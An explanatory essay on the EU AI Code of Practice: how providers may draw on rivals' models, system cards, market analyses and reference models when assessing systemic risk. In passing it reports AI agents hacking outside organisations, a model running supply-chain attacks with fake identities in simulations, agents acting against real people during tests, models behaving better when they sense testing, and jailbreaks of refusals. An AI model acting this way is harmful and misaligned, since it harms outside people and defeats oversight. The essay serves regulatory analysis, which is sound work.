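# Other providers' models as evidence of a general-purpose AI model's risks

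## What the EU Code asks of AI providers before a release

General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. In the European Union, a company that releases one of the most advanced of these models must by law assess the large-scale harm it could do and reduce the risk. Besides testing the model, the company can learn about this risk from models that other companies have already released, including what those models can do, what their developers have published about them, and what has gone wrong with them.

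A company that follows the EU's code of practice, which most of the leading developers have signed, may use rivals' system cards as evidence about a model it wants to release, but it must also test its own model and justify the release to a regulator. A system card is a developer's public document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. If three rivals already sell models of about the same strength, and their cards all report that the model gave novices only slight help in planning a biological attack, the company has some reason to expect little danger of this kind from its own model. But it trained its model on different data, may offer it with different tools, and can't always tell from a system card how hard the rival's testers tried.

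### Capabilities, propensities and the rest

A capability is what a model can do when someone makes it try. For example, a model that writes software may be able to find an unknown flaw in a web server. A propensity is what a model tends to do. Two models may be equally able to break into a server, but only one may do so unasked because that is the quickest way to finish its task. An affordance is what the model's setting lets it do. With an internet connection and a thousand copies running at once, the same model can cause far more damage than in a chat window.

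A safeguard is a measure that limits harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for working attack code. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full capability in a test. A model given a debugger and ten hours may break into a system that it failed to break into in ten minutes, so a low score can result from a weak model or inadequate elicitation. A system card might report the model's score on a set of hacking exercises, and a good one also describes the tools and time the model had.

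### The duty in the AI Act

The legal duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. It applies to providers, the companies that develop a model and place it on the market, if their model carries what the Act calls systemic risk. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties under the article, which are to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. For the second duty, RGPD's *Article 55* says providers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether the risks stem from developing the model, selling it or using it. This wording doesn't specify how many tests a provider must run or how far it may rely on a rival's tests.

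Other companies' models matter even earlier, in the definition of which models the duty covers. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to "high-impact capabilities" and can spread widely, with a significant effect on the EU market. Article 3(64) then defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A model at the frontier in 2025 may therefore fall well short of the standard a year later, even if it is unchanged, because rivals have released stronger ones. A company also cannot apply the definition to its own model without knowing something about other companies' models. On a plain reading, "recorded" means that somebody has measured the capability and written it down, so a capability that a rival never tested for would not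 raise the standard.

In practice, whether a model is covered depends largely on how much computation its training took. Under Article 51, in the copy at ai-act-law.eu, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can also classify a model by its own decision. The threshold is much cruder than the definition. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In July 2025, in a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and that it would then no longer identify the most advanced ones. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold and give providers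 a quick way to contest the presumption.

### The Code and its Signatories

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) supplies the detail that Article 55 lacks. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from providers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk.

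Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a provider that neither signs the Code nor meets a European harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 Signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, as CSET noted at the time, and it is not on the list.

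The legal protection that comes with signing the Code is not entirely clear. The safer reading is that a Signatory gets a recognised route to compliance and less paperwork, but that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could still find that the Signatory had fallen short. The Code's own objectives, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include the caveat that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Early commentary from CSET said that Signatories would enjoy a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would take adherence to the Code as compliance with the Act, but Article 55 attaches that presumption to harmonised standards.

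The chairs asked for a review of the safety chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. As of September 2026, the Commission's page showed no revised version.

### From a list of risks to a Model Report

Before a Signatory places a model on the market, it must complete a full round of risk assessment. The first step is risk identification, in which the Signatory lists the risks that could stem from the model, drawing on general research, past incidents and what it knows about its own model and similar ones. Other providers' system cards are useful even at this step. If one describes a model that noticed it was being tested and behaved better as a result, the Signatory has reason to consider the same problem in its own model.

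Four risks go on the list whatever the company thinks of them:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, which includes making it much easier for malicious people to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or making their attacks much worse.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks, for instance through automated discovery of software flaws.
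- Harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, by persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

Beyond these four, the company has to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then writes scenarios that each describe one way a risk might lead to harm.

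Analysis follows, risk by risk. Commitment 3 of the chapter divides it into five elements, which may overlap and which the company may have to repeat:

1. Gathering model-independent information, that is, information not tied to one model. Literature reviews, incident databases and expert interviews are among the suggested methods, and so are market analyses of what other companies' models can do.
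2. Evaluating the model itself, with benchmarks, attempts to break its safeguards, studies of how much it helps people, and other tests.
3. Modelling the risk, which means working out the pathways from the model to the harm.
4. Estimating the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate" or "critical".
5. Monitoring the model once it is on the market.

The three system cards belong mainly to the first element, but they also bear on the second, because Signatories must use model-independent information to inform the design of their tests. If a card describes a trick that got past a rival's refusals, the company should try it on its own model. Testing that model is still a substantial job. The tests have to include open-ended exploration, and the elicitation has to be at least as good as what the relevant attackers could manage. The chapter gives 20 business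 days as a suitable minimum for most risks and test methods, and outside evaluators must normally take part. Monitoring differs from the other elements because a model that nobody has used yet has no record in the market. For a first release, the only such record is that of older models and other companies' models.

The company must then decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has set out in its Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages risk. For each of the four specified risks, the criteria must be measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. A tier might begin where a model can guide someone with basic laboratory training through producing a known pathogen. The company must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something, the model may improve later, and users may find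 a way around the safeguards. If the risks are unacceptable, the company must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards, and start again from identifying the risks.

The weak point is that each company chooses its own tiers. It can also change them shortly before a launch, because a Signatory may revise its Framework if it keeps the document up to the state of the art, records how and why it made the change, and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. CSET's argument that fixing the tiers in advance at least stops a provider from adjusting its tolerance just before a launch is therefore a little too strong.

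The company records this reasoning in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. A company acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The report must contain a detailed case for why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that case would fail. It must also include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, an account of how the company elicited the model, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A serious incident can force the company to reopen the report, even if the incident involved only a similar model. Some of these duties are lighter if the model qualifies under the Code as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

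The AI Office sees the Model Report without redactions unless national security law forbids it. Signatories need to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it, a limit that CSET regretted. System cards are a separate practice, and the chapter's glossary has no entry for them. The company with three rivals will therefore normally read their system cards but not their Model Reports.

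### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

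The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to dozens of companies after a summer of security incidents at large AI laboratories, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, found the "simple request for information" less simple than its title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. On 11 September a Commission spokesman reminded providers that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

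By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. The Act's text offers support for both answers. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, but Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development.

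In late November the Commission was still collecting facts, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It had asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and its safety and security practices. It also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The same newsletter describes an open letter signed by civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them, including the results of providers' evaluations.

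## Market analyses and "similar models"

Under the Code, a company can use what it knows about other companies' models in two ways. It can survey the market to see what models in general can now do, which the Code calls a market analysis. It can also take account of what people have learned about the models that most resemble its own, which the Code calls similar models.

### What the terms cover

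The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) lists market analyses in Measure 3.1 as one way of gathering model-independent information, for example an analysis "focused on capabilities of other models available on the market". The glossary describes this information as "not tied to a specific model", but it can inform risk assessment and mitigation across several models.

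A rival's system card fits this definition badly because it reports facts about one model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, covers how well that model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) and how it behaves in realistic work settings. A company could read "a specific model" as "our own model", which would let in anything about a competitor's model. But Measure 3.1 also lists reviews of training data for signs of tampering, and this fits poorly with that reading because the data a company can most easily review is its own.

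It seems more natural to treat another provider's model card as raw material for a market analysis. If four companies' cards all describe models that can find unknown software flaws, the company doing the analysis can conclude that frontier models in general have this ability, and it could still do so if one of the cards turned out to be wrong. A result that concerns only GPT-6 Astra doesn't support a general conclusion of this kind.

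The glossary defines a similar model as a general-purpose AI model "assumed to have materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances", given the public or private information available to the Signatory. Because the similarity need only be assumed, the Signatory doesn't have to prove it or have access to the other model. The similar model may be a rival's or the Signatory's own, and it need not carry systemic risk.

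The definition leaves out safeguards, so a model with strong filters and a model with hardly any can count as similar. This is helpful if the company wants to know what its model could do if misused, but misleading if it wants to predict what will happen after release. The glossary also defines "model" as a single version in comparisons between models. GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards switched off, as some testers receive it, is a different version from the public one, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

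### Where similar models enter the assessment

Similar models first matter when a Signatory lists the risks that its own model might pose. Measure 2.1 requires information about similar models separately from model-independent information, which supports treating the two as distinct. A market analysis is only one of eight suggested methods for gathering model-independent information, so a Signatory could use others instead. It will probably need some kind of market survey anyway, because it can't tell which models resemble its own without looking at what is available.

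Signatories must also take this information into account when they model and estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable, so filing a system card under the wrong heading does little harm.

The heading could matter more for the design of tests, because model-independent information must inform that design. Measure 3.2 has no matching sentence about similar models, but Appendix 3.2 fills part of the gap. It requires the company to test its model with tools and settings that match the expected use, including the ways people already use similar models. Suppose the company plans to sell its model as a chat assistant, but customers have connected similar models to software that lets the models run programs on a server. If the company knows about this and can't rule out the same use of its own model, it has to test the model with equivalent tools.

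Serious incidents and near misses involving similar models can also oblige a company to reassess its Framework, and not only its Model Report.

### Warnings and reassurances

If a similar model proved dangerous, a company can reason that its own may be dangerous too. It can also reason that its model is safe because a similar one proved safe, but this argument needs more evidence at every step.

Both start from a finding about the other model. One successful attack in a fair test shows that a model can carry out the attack, but one failure doesn't show that it can't. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of independent attempts. Ten test runs will then all fail about 90% of the time, while an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failures in ten runs don't even rule out a true success rate of 25% at the usual 95% confidence level. These figures account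 only for chance, and repeating the same test won't reveal inadequate elicitation. A lack of known misuse on the market has similar problems as evidence, since perhaps nobody has tried to misuse the model yet, or nobody has noticed.

The next premise is that the models are alike. If another provider's model is used as a warning, the two models need only be roughly alike in the dangerous capability, because the conclusion is only that the new model may be dangerous. If it is used as reassurance, the new model must be no worse in anything that affects the risk. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A rival's model that was as capable as Astra but refused as rarely as Sol would let through almost five times as many of these requests as Astra. So even if nobody used Astra for a serious attack in its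 first months, that would be poor evidence that the rival's model was safe.

Propensities are no easier to match. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, in simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and pushed malicious code into mock open-source projects. It carried out such attacks in 29.2% of the simulations, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The two tests measured different things, so both results can be right. A competitor that had read only OpenAI's result would have thought Astra more restrained than it was, and might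 have concluded that models of its generation stay within their limits.

A company is also more likely to catch a mistaken warning than a mistaken reassurance before people start using the model, because it responds to a warning by testing more and to a reassurance by testing less.

Hypothetical figures show how far apart the two standards of evidence can be. Suppose a round of cyber testing costs €10 million, an attack made possible by the model would cost society €5 billion, and testing has a 50% chance of preventing it. Testing is then worth its cost if the probability of the attack is above 0.4%. Evidence for a warning only has to make a probability above 0.4% plausible, whereas evidence for a reassurance has to justify confidence that the probability is lower, which is hard to do with a rival's system card.

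The Code's recitals support the same conclusion. In them, Signatories accept that they will often have to use state-of-the-art measures unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A Signatory that wants the lighter duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model must also meet a stricter test than the one for a "similar model", where an assumption of similarity is enough.

The best argument against heeding every warning is that false alarms cost money and delay useful models. Each release of a strong model is a potential warning to every other company. A full round of testing takes weeks, and the Code anticipates that some Signatories will have trouble finding outside evaluators. Delay also harms people outside the company, because a model that can break into networks can also help defenders find and repair flaws. If a delay costs the public €90 million in lost benefits,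 the break-even probability in the example rises from 0.4% to 4%. The recitals also give this objection some support, since they call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk and say that Signatories need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. But they also recognise the precautionary principle, particularly where the scientific data don't yet permit a complete assessment.

This is a good argument against stopping a release over any warning. It is a much weaker argument against using warnings to decide what to test, because the company can start with a cheap test and pay for an expensive one only if the first result is worrying.

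### METR's presumption for biological risk

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for companies that need a Framework under the Code. The template was last updated in August 2025. One of its risk tiers begins where a model can give non-experts expert-level, interactive guidance that significantly raises their chances of developing, acquiring or using a chemical or biological weapon able to kill more than 100 people.

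A quiz can't measure that directly, so the template refers to three models from 2025: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Their developers had decided, as a precaution, that the models might have reached the companies' own versions of this tier, and had added safeguards. Under the template, a company presumes that a new model with similar scores on biology benchmarks has also reached the tier, "unless future evidence" indicates otherwise. METR's example of such evidence is a wet-lab study, which measures how much a model helps people with real laboratory work.

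Besides prompting another test, the presumption would require the company to have safeguards in place before releasing such a model. The company would have to check the identity of users who want the model's advanced chemical and biological capabilities, monitor for misuse, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and filter its inputs and outputs. It could not release the parameters for download. The safeguards would also have to withstand thousands of hours of jailbreak attempts without anyone finding a universal jailbreak.

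The rule works only as a warning, since a model with lower scores isn't presumed safe. Its main weakness is that the three developers had not shown that their models were dangerous. If they were too cautious, every company that adopts the rule repeats their error, and correcting it with a wet-lab study is slow and expensive. METR also cautions that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to real-world harm, and that the template doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

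The three comparison models are also older now. By late 2026, a new frontier model would very likely match the biology scores of all three, so the presumption applies by default to nearly all frontier models and no longer separates the more dangerous ones from the less dangerous ones. For biological weapons, this default still seems reasonable because direct evidence takes so long to collect.

### A market analysis for cyber offence

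A company can test hacking ability directly, and much faster, so it only has to rely on a market analysis of cyber offence until it has its own results. Suppose the company with three rivals finishes training a model in December 2026, and the model does about as well as GPT-6 Astra on public programming benchmarks.

The question must be one that tests can answer. METR's template has a tier for models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. The template measures this with challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, which the model must solve with 50% reliability. The company might therefore ask whether its model could break into a well-protected company network, without human help, for less than an expert would charge.

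For comparison, the company should choose models stronger and weaker than its own, including some that failed. AISI tested three OpenAI models on the same simulated network: GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these all come from one developer, the company should add Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and the older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on an easier network.

The most important independent results are in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for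 GPT-6 Astra, probably less than an experienced security tester charges for a day.

The earlier results suggest that other developers' models can catch up. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's easier network, which AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains are not limited to a single model family.

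A second evaluator found a less abrupt change between OpenAI's models. Irregular, a security company, ran tests with OpenAI and reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). These tests are less independent than AISI's, but they may be more useful for judging where a new model stands. On Zero Energy, Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded, so a company whose model falls between them can't predict whether its model would succeed. A large set of challenges grouped by difficulty gives a finer measure.

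The company then has to consider the conditions of the AISI tests. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes most of them.

| Condition on Zero Energy | Bearing on a real attack |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | The results show what the models can do, not what the public can get from them |
| Automated protection was running, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack | Easier than a network with an active security team |
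| A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended | Easier |
| One Windows protection was off, and the software updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier than a fully updated network |
| The network was small, with no cloud identity services, old systems or real users | Could go either way, since old systems and careless users often let attackers in |
| The models had no human help, and AISI thought that bigger budgets or better supporting software could improve the results | Harder than for a skilled attacker using the same model |

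AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so even OpenAI's customers may be using a somewhat different model. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged.

The warning still holds under these conditions, so until its own tests show otherwise, the company should assume that its model may be able to take over a hardened network that nobody is actively defending, if an attacker gets past the model's safeguards. The company can't infer that the model would beat a live security team. Even if its model had been closer to Sol, the company could not have taken Sol's failures as reassurance, because Sol still solved 34 of Irregular's challenges and, as Zorz notes, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

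A sensible next step is to run a graded set of hacking challenges with the model's refusals switched off. The company should test GPT-5.6 Sol or another released model alongside it if it can get suitable access. If the new model scores near or above GPT-6 Astra, the company should move on to a complete simulated network. The time limit matters because GPT-6.2 Astra's median success took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, so a test that stopped after ten hours would have missed at least half of each model's successes. The company should also fill the gaps in AISI's evidence by adding active defenders, measuring how much the model helps a skilled person, and attacking its own safeguards.

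These tests can take months to set up and can do damage. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents with internet access acted against real people. The institute tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them before resuming most of its work around the start of October. A company following up the warning would need similar precautions.

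## The test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

A Signatory is excused from some of its duties if its model passes the test in Appendix 2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Signatory must show that its model poses no materially greater systemic risk than an existing model, which it chooses as its safe reference model. It can then, for example, release its model without having independent evaluators test it for that risk. The test is optional, and the Signatory applies it itself, without asking the AI Office for approval first.

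Suppose a company released a large model in January 2026 after a full assessment. In December it wants to release a smaller model, trained from scratch, that costs a tenth as much to run. The company hopes to use the January model as the reference for cyber offence.

### Choosing a safe reference model

A reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
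2. The Signatory has "sufficient visibility" into its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The January model meets the first condition because of its assessment. A model from before 10 July 2025 meets it by its date alone, even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard. This is generous but probably does little harm, because the strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of those of mid-2025. A new frontier model would rarely score low enough to match one that old.

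The date also means that a model released later that July can't serve as a reference until it has had a full assessment. The AI Act gives its provider until August 2027 to comply, so the model may be on the market without that assessment.

The Code assumes that a Signatory has visibility into any model it developed itself. It also assumes this for someone else's model if the Signatory has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment, including the parameters. The wording doesn't rule out other cases, so a company could try to argue that it knows enough about a rival's model without having the parameters, but it would have to justify that claim itself.

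The assumption can be too favorable to a company's own models. For example, the company may never have measured how readily an old model manipulates people, and it can't learn this from owning the parameters without running a test.

The last condition requires only that no evidence of problems has emerged. The November 2025 version of METR's template lists monitoring after release and serious incident reports as possible sources of such evidence. A model with few users will generate little monitoring data and few incident reports, so a clean record means more for a widely used model.

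### Comparing the new model with it

The new model must meet three conditions of its own. First, the company must identify the risks and must not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the new model leads to harm. If the January model works only in a chat window and the December model can run programs on a customer's server, an attacker could leave the December model to work through a network on its own. That scenario is materially different, so the December model fails this condition regardless of its test scores.

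On relevant, state-of-the-art, "light-weight" benchmarks, the new model's scores must also all be lower than the reference model's, or equal to them within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor increase in capability if it causes no material increase in the risk. This exception is sensible, since a model that gains one point on one benchmark out of twenty hardly poses a new danger. But it makes the most numerical part of the test depend partly on the company's judgement.

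The "light-weight" benchmarks used for this comparison must meet the standards in Appendix 3 because they fall under Measure 3.2. This distinguishes them from the "lighter-touch" evaluations that the Code allows during development, which need not meet those standards. The standards include a duty to elicit the model at least as well as the relevant attackers could. The company may use a short automated set of hacking exercises, but it can't run the set with a poor prompt and no tools and then report a low score.

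The benchmark condition depends on the quality of the benchmarks. The examples in the METR template include two benchmarks for hacking and four for biology and chemistry, but for harmful manipulation only two studies of how persuasive AI-written text is. Read literally, the condition is met when a company has no relevant benchmark, because there is no score that is too high. I doubt that reading would be accepted, because the recitals require Signatories to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose. A test that is too easy for both models is also a problem. If each solves 98 tasks out of 100, the new model could be much stronger and the scores wouldn't show it.

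Finally, there must be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially greater. This condition covers the same characteristics as the visibility condition. They include safeguards, which are not part of the definition of a similar model, so a new model with weaker filters can fail the test even if its capabilities are the same.

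The lower price of the December model is a harder case. Even if both models have the same small chance of breaking into a server on each attempt, an attacker who can afford ten attempts with the January model can afford a hundred with the December model, and is much more likely to get in at least once. The December model therefore poses more risk despite its equal benchmark scores. The Code lists scalability and computing power among the sources of systemic risk, so the company should treat the lower price as a relevant difference. It might be able to offset the difference by monitoring its users more closely. The wording seems to allow this, since it concerns differences that increase the risk, but the company would have to show that the monitoring works.

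Propensities matter here because capability benchmarks mostly don't measure them. A model that is slightly worse at hacking may still be more dangerous if it hacks without being asked. Architecture can matter for a similar reason. If the new model does more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, its developer may find misbehaviour harder to catch, even if the model is no more capable.

The word "known" creates a bad incentive, because a company that learns little about the reference model will also know of few differences. The visibility condition and the safety margin both limit this.

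### The safety margin, the risk and the version

The company must allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when it judges the visibility, the scores and the known differences. The Code mentions measurement errors and a lack of information about the reference model as sources of uncertainty, but it gives no figure for the margin.

Suppose the January model solves 40 out of 100 hacking tasks and the December model solves 40 as well. The scores are equal, so the company might think that the December model passes. But if it believes that its tests could understate the December model's ability by five tasks, it should want a score of 35 or less. The negligible margin of error favours the new model and the safety margin counts against it, and with a poorly understood reference the safety margin should be much the larger of the two. (How to set such margins properly is a statistical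 question.)

The company must make the comparison separately for each systemic risk. The December model might qualify for cyber offence but not for biological weapons, perhaps because its training data included far more virology. The company would then have to carry out the full set of duties for biological weapons. Since a reference is also safe only "with regard to a systemic risk", the company could apparently use one reference for cyber offence and a different one for manipulation. I don't object to that in principle, as long as the company doesn't pick each reference because it is the most dangerous one that still qualifies.

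The test compares single versions, whereas in most of the risk assessment "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk. The company therefore has to specify which version of the December model it is comparing with which version of the January model.

This leaves room for abuse, because a heavily filtered version of the December model might look safer than an unfiltered version of the January model. If the company then claimed the exemptions for the December model as a whole, outside evaluators could lose access to its unfiltered version, even though nobody had compared that version with any other model. Comparing the filtered versions with each other, and the unfiltered versions with each other, would avoid this.

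### What the company is excused from

The exemptions appear in different parts of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and they differ in how much of the model has to qualify.

| Duty | Effect of the status | Where the model must qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Independent external evaluations before release (Appendix 3.5) | The company may rely on its own evaluations | For the risk concerned |
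| Free access for independent evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | The company need not offer its most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, or their reasoning traces | For the same risk |
| An updated Model Report at least every six months for the company's most capable models (Measure 7.6) | No regular update, but events can still require one | For every identified risk |
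| A published summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | No publication | Not specified |
| A published summary of the Framework (Measure 10.2) | No publication | All of the company's models must qualify |

It is unclear whether a company can skip publishing its Model Report summary altogether if its model qualifies for only one risk. METR takes a cautious view in its November template, under which the company reduces public transparency only for the risks where it has established similarity. That seems right to me, because otherwise a company could use a harmless result on manipulation to avoid publishing anything about biological weapons.

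The exemption from six-monthly updates is narrower than it looks because the duty applies only to a company's most capable models. The December model may never have been one of them. The exemption would matter more to a company whose best new model is no stronger than its last one, or to one well behind the frontier that has enough information about a stronger model to use that model as a reference.

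A company whose model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" must still do most of the required work, including identifying the risks, evaluating the model internally and completing the other steps of the assessment. It must also keep its safeguards in place, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. A separate security rule exempts some models that are weaker than an open-weight model, whether or not they have this status.

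The company must still give the AI Office a Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the report must justify how the reference model meets its conditions and how the new model meets the conditions for being similarly safe or safer. If no independent evaluator took part, Measure 7.4 requires an explanation of that too.

It is less certain whether the internal evaluations may be lighter. Measure 3.2 contains no exception for similarly safe models, and Appendix 3.5 waives only the requirement for external evaluations. But Appendix 2 refers to "exempted and/or reduced" parts of the assessment, and under the recitals, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. A company could reasonably spend less time on a model that is clearly weaker than its predecessor, but running only the light-weight benchmarks would be risky.

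The scheme's main weakness is that every exemption in the table reduces what outsiders can see or check, while the company decides whether it qualifies. The comparison covers only differences that the company knows about or could reasonably foresee. A company that relies only on its own tests may not know about a dangerous propensity, as the contrast between OpenAI's and AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggests.

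The case for the exemptions is that qualified evaluators are scarce, and spending a month on a slightly weaker copy of last year's model leaves them less time for a new and stronger one. The AI Office also receives the full justification and can now evaluate models itself. I find this persuasive for a small model from the same developer when the reference model has already had a thorough external evaluation, but much less so when the reference model qualified only because of its date.

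### Losing a reference, and chains of references

Suppose that in March 2027 criminals use the January model to shut down a hospital network, and the company concludes that the model's cyber risk is no longer acceptable. The January model then loses its status as a reference. The company has six months to find another reference against which the December model qualifies. If it can't, it must treat the December model as subject to all the duties in the chapter and complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

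During those six months, the December model can stay on the market without an external evaluation. That is a long time if the incident shows a weakness that both models share. But the six months apply only to the duties that the company had been excused from. The Code counts reference models among similar models, so the attack can also require the company to update the December model's report within "a reasonable amount of time". And if the company finds that the December model's own risk is unacceptable, it has to act without waiting for September, for instance by restricting or withdrawing the model.

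The six months seem to run from the day the reference loses its status, even if the company learns of this later. This makes little difference when the reference is the company's own model, but the first sign of trouble with a rival's model might be in a report that only the rival and the AI Office have read.

The December model probably can't serve as the reference for the next model until it has completed the parts of the assessment from which it was exempted. A reference released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and under Appendix 2 the company would still have to complete the exempted parts if the model lost its "similarly safe or safer" status. A company could reply that it had completed everything that applied to it.

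The answer matters because small increases add up. If each of five successive models scores two percentage points higher than the one before, and the company dismisses each increase as minor, the fifth model is ten points above the original reference. This could happen without an independent evaluator testing any of the five. Even if the AI Office accepted such chains of comparisons, a careful company would compare every new model with the original reference.

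### How a company might write the rule

METR has drafted this part of a Framework for an imaginary company. The draft follows Appendix 2 closely, and most of it could go into a real Framework with few changes. In it, the company promises to carry out full assessments wherever the model doesn't qualify, to watch for unexpected capabilities or behaviour, and to revise its decision if new information emerges. The company also records the reasons for each decision in its Model Reports.

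The August 2025 version listed lighter-touch evaluations among the things the company "may" do for a qualifying model, which made them look like a concession. In November, METR moved them to the list of things the company "will still" do. The November version also fills a gap in Appendix 2, whose six-month rule covers only the loss of a reference. If the decision fails for another reason, such as the company giving the December model internet access, the company applies its full Framework again, with no grace period.

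Some of the wording is looser than the Code's. The November text requires that the company identify no "new" scenarios, whereas the Code refers to materially different ones. A much cheaper version of a familiar attack could be materially different without being new. METR also treats access to a model's parameters and training details as enough visibility, while the Code assumes visibility only where the company has all the information needed for a full assessment, which could include past test results and details of the safeguards.

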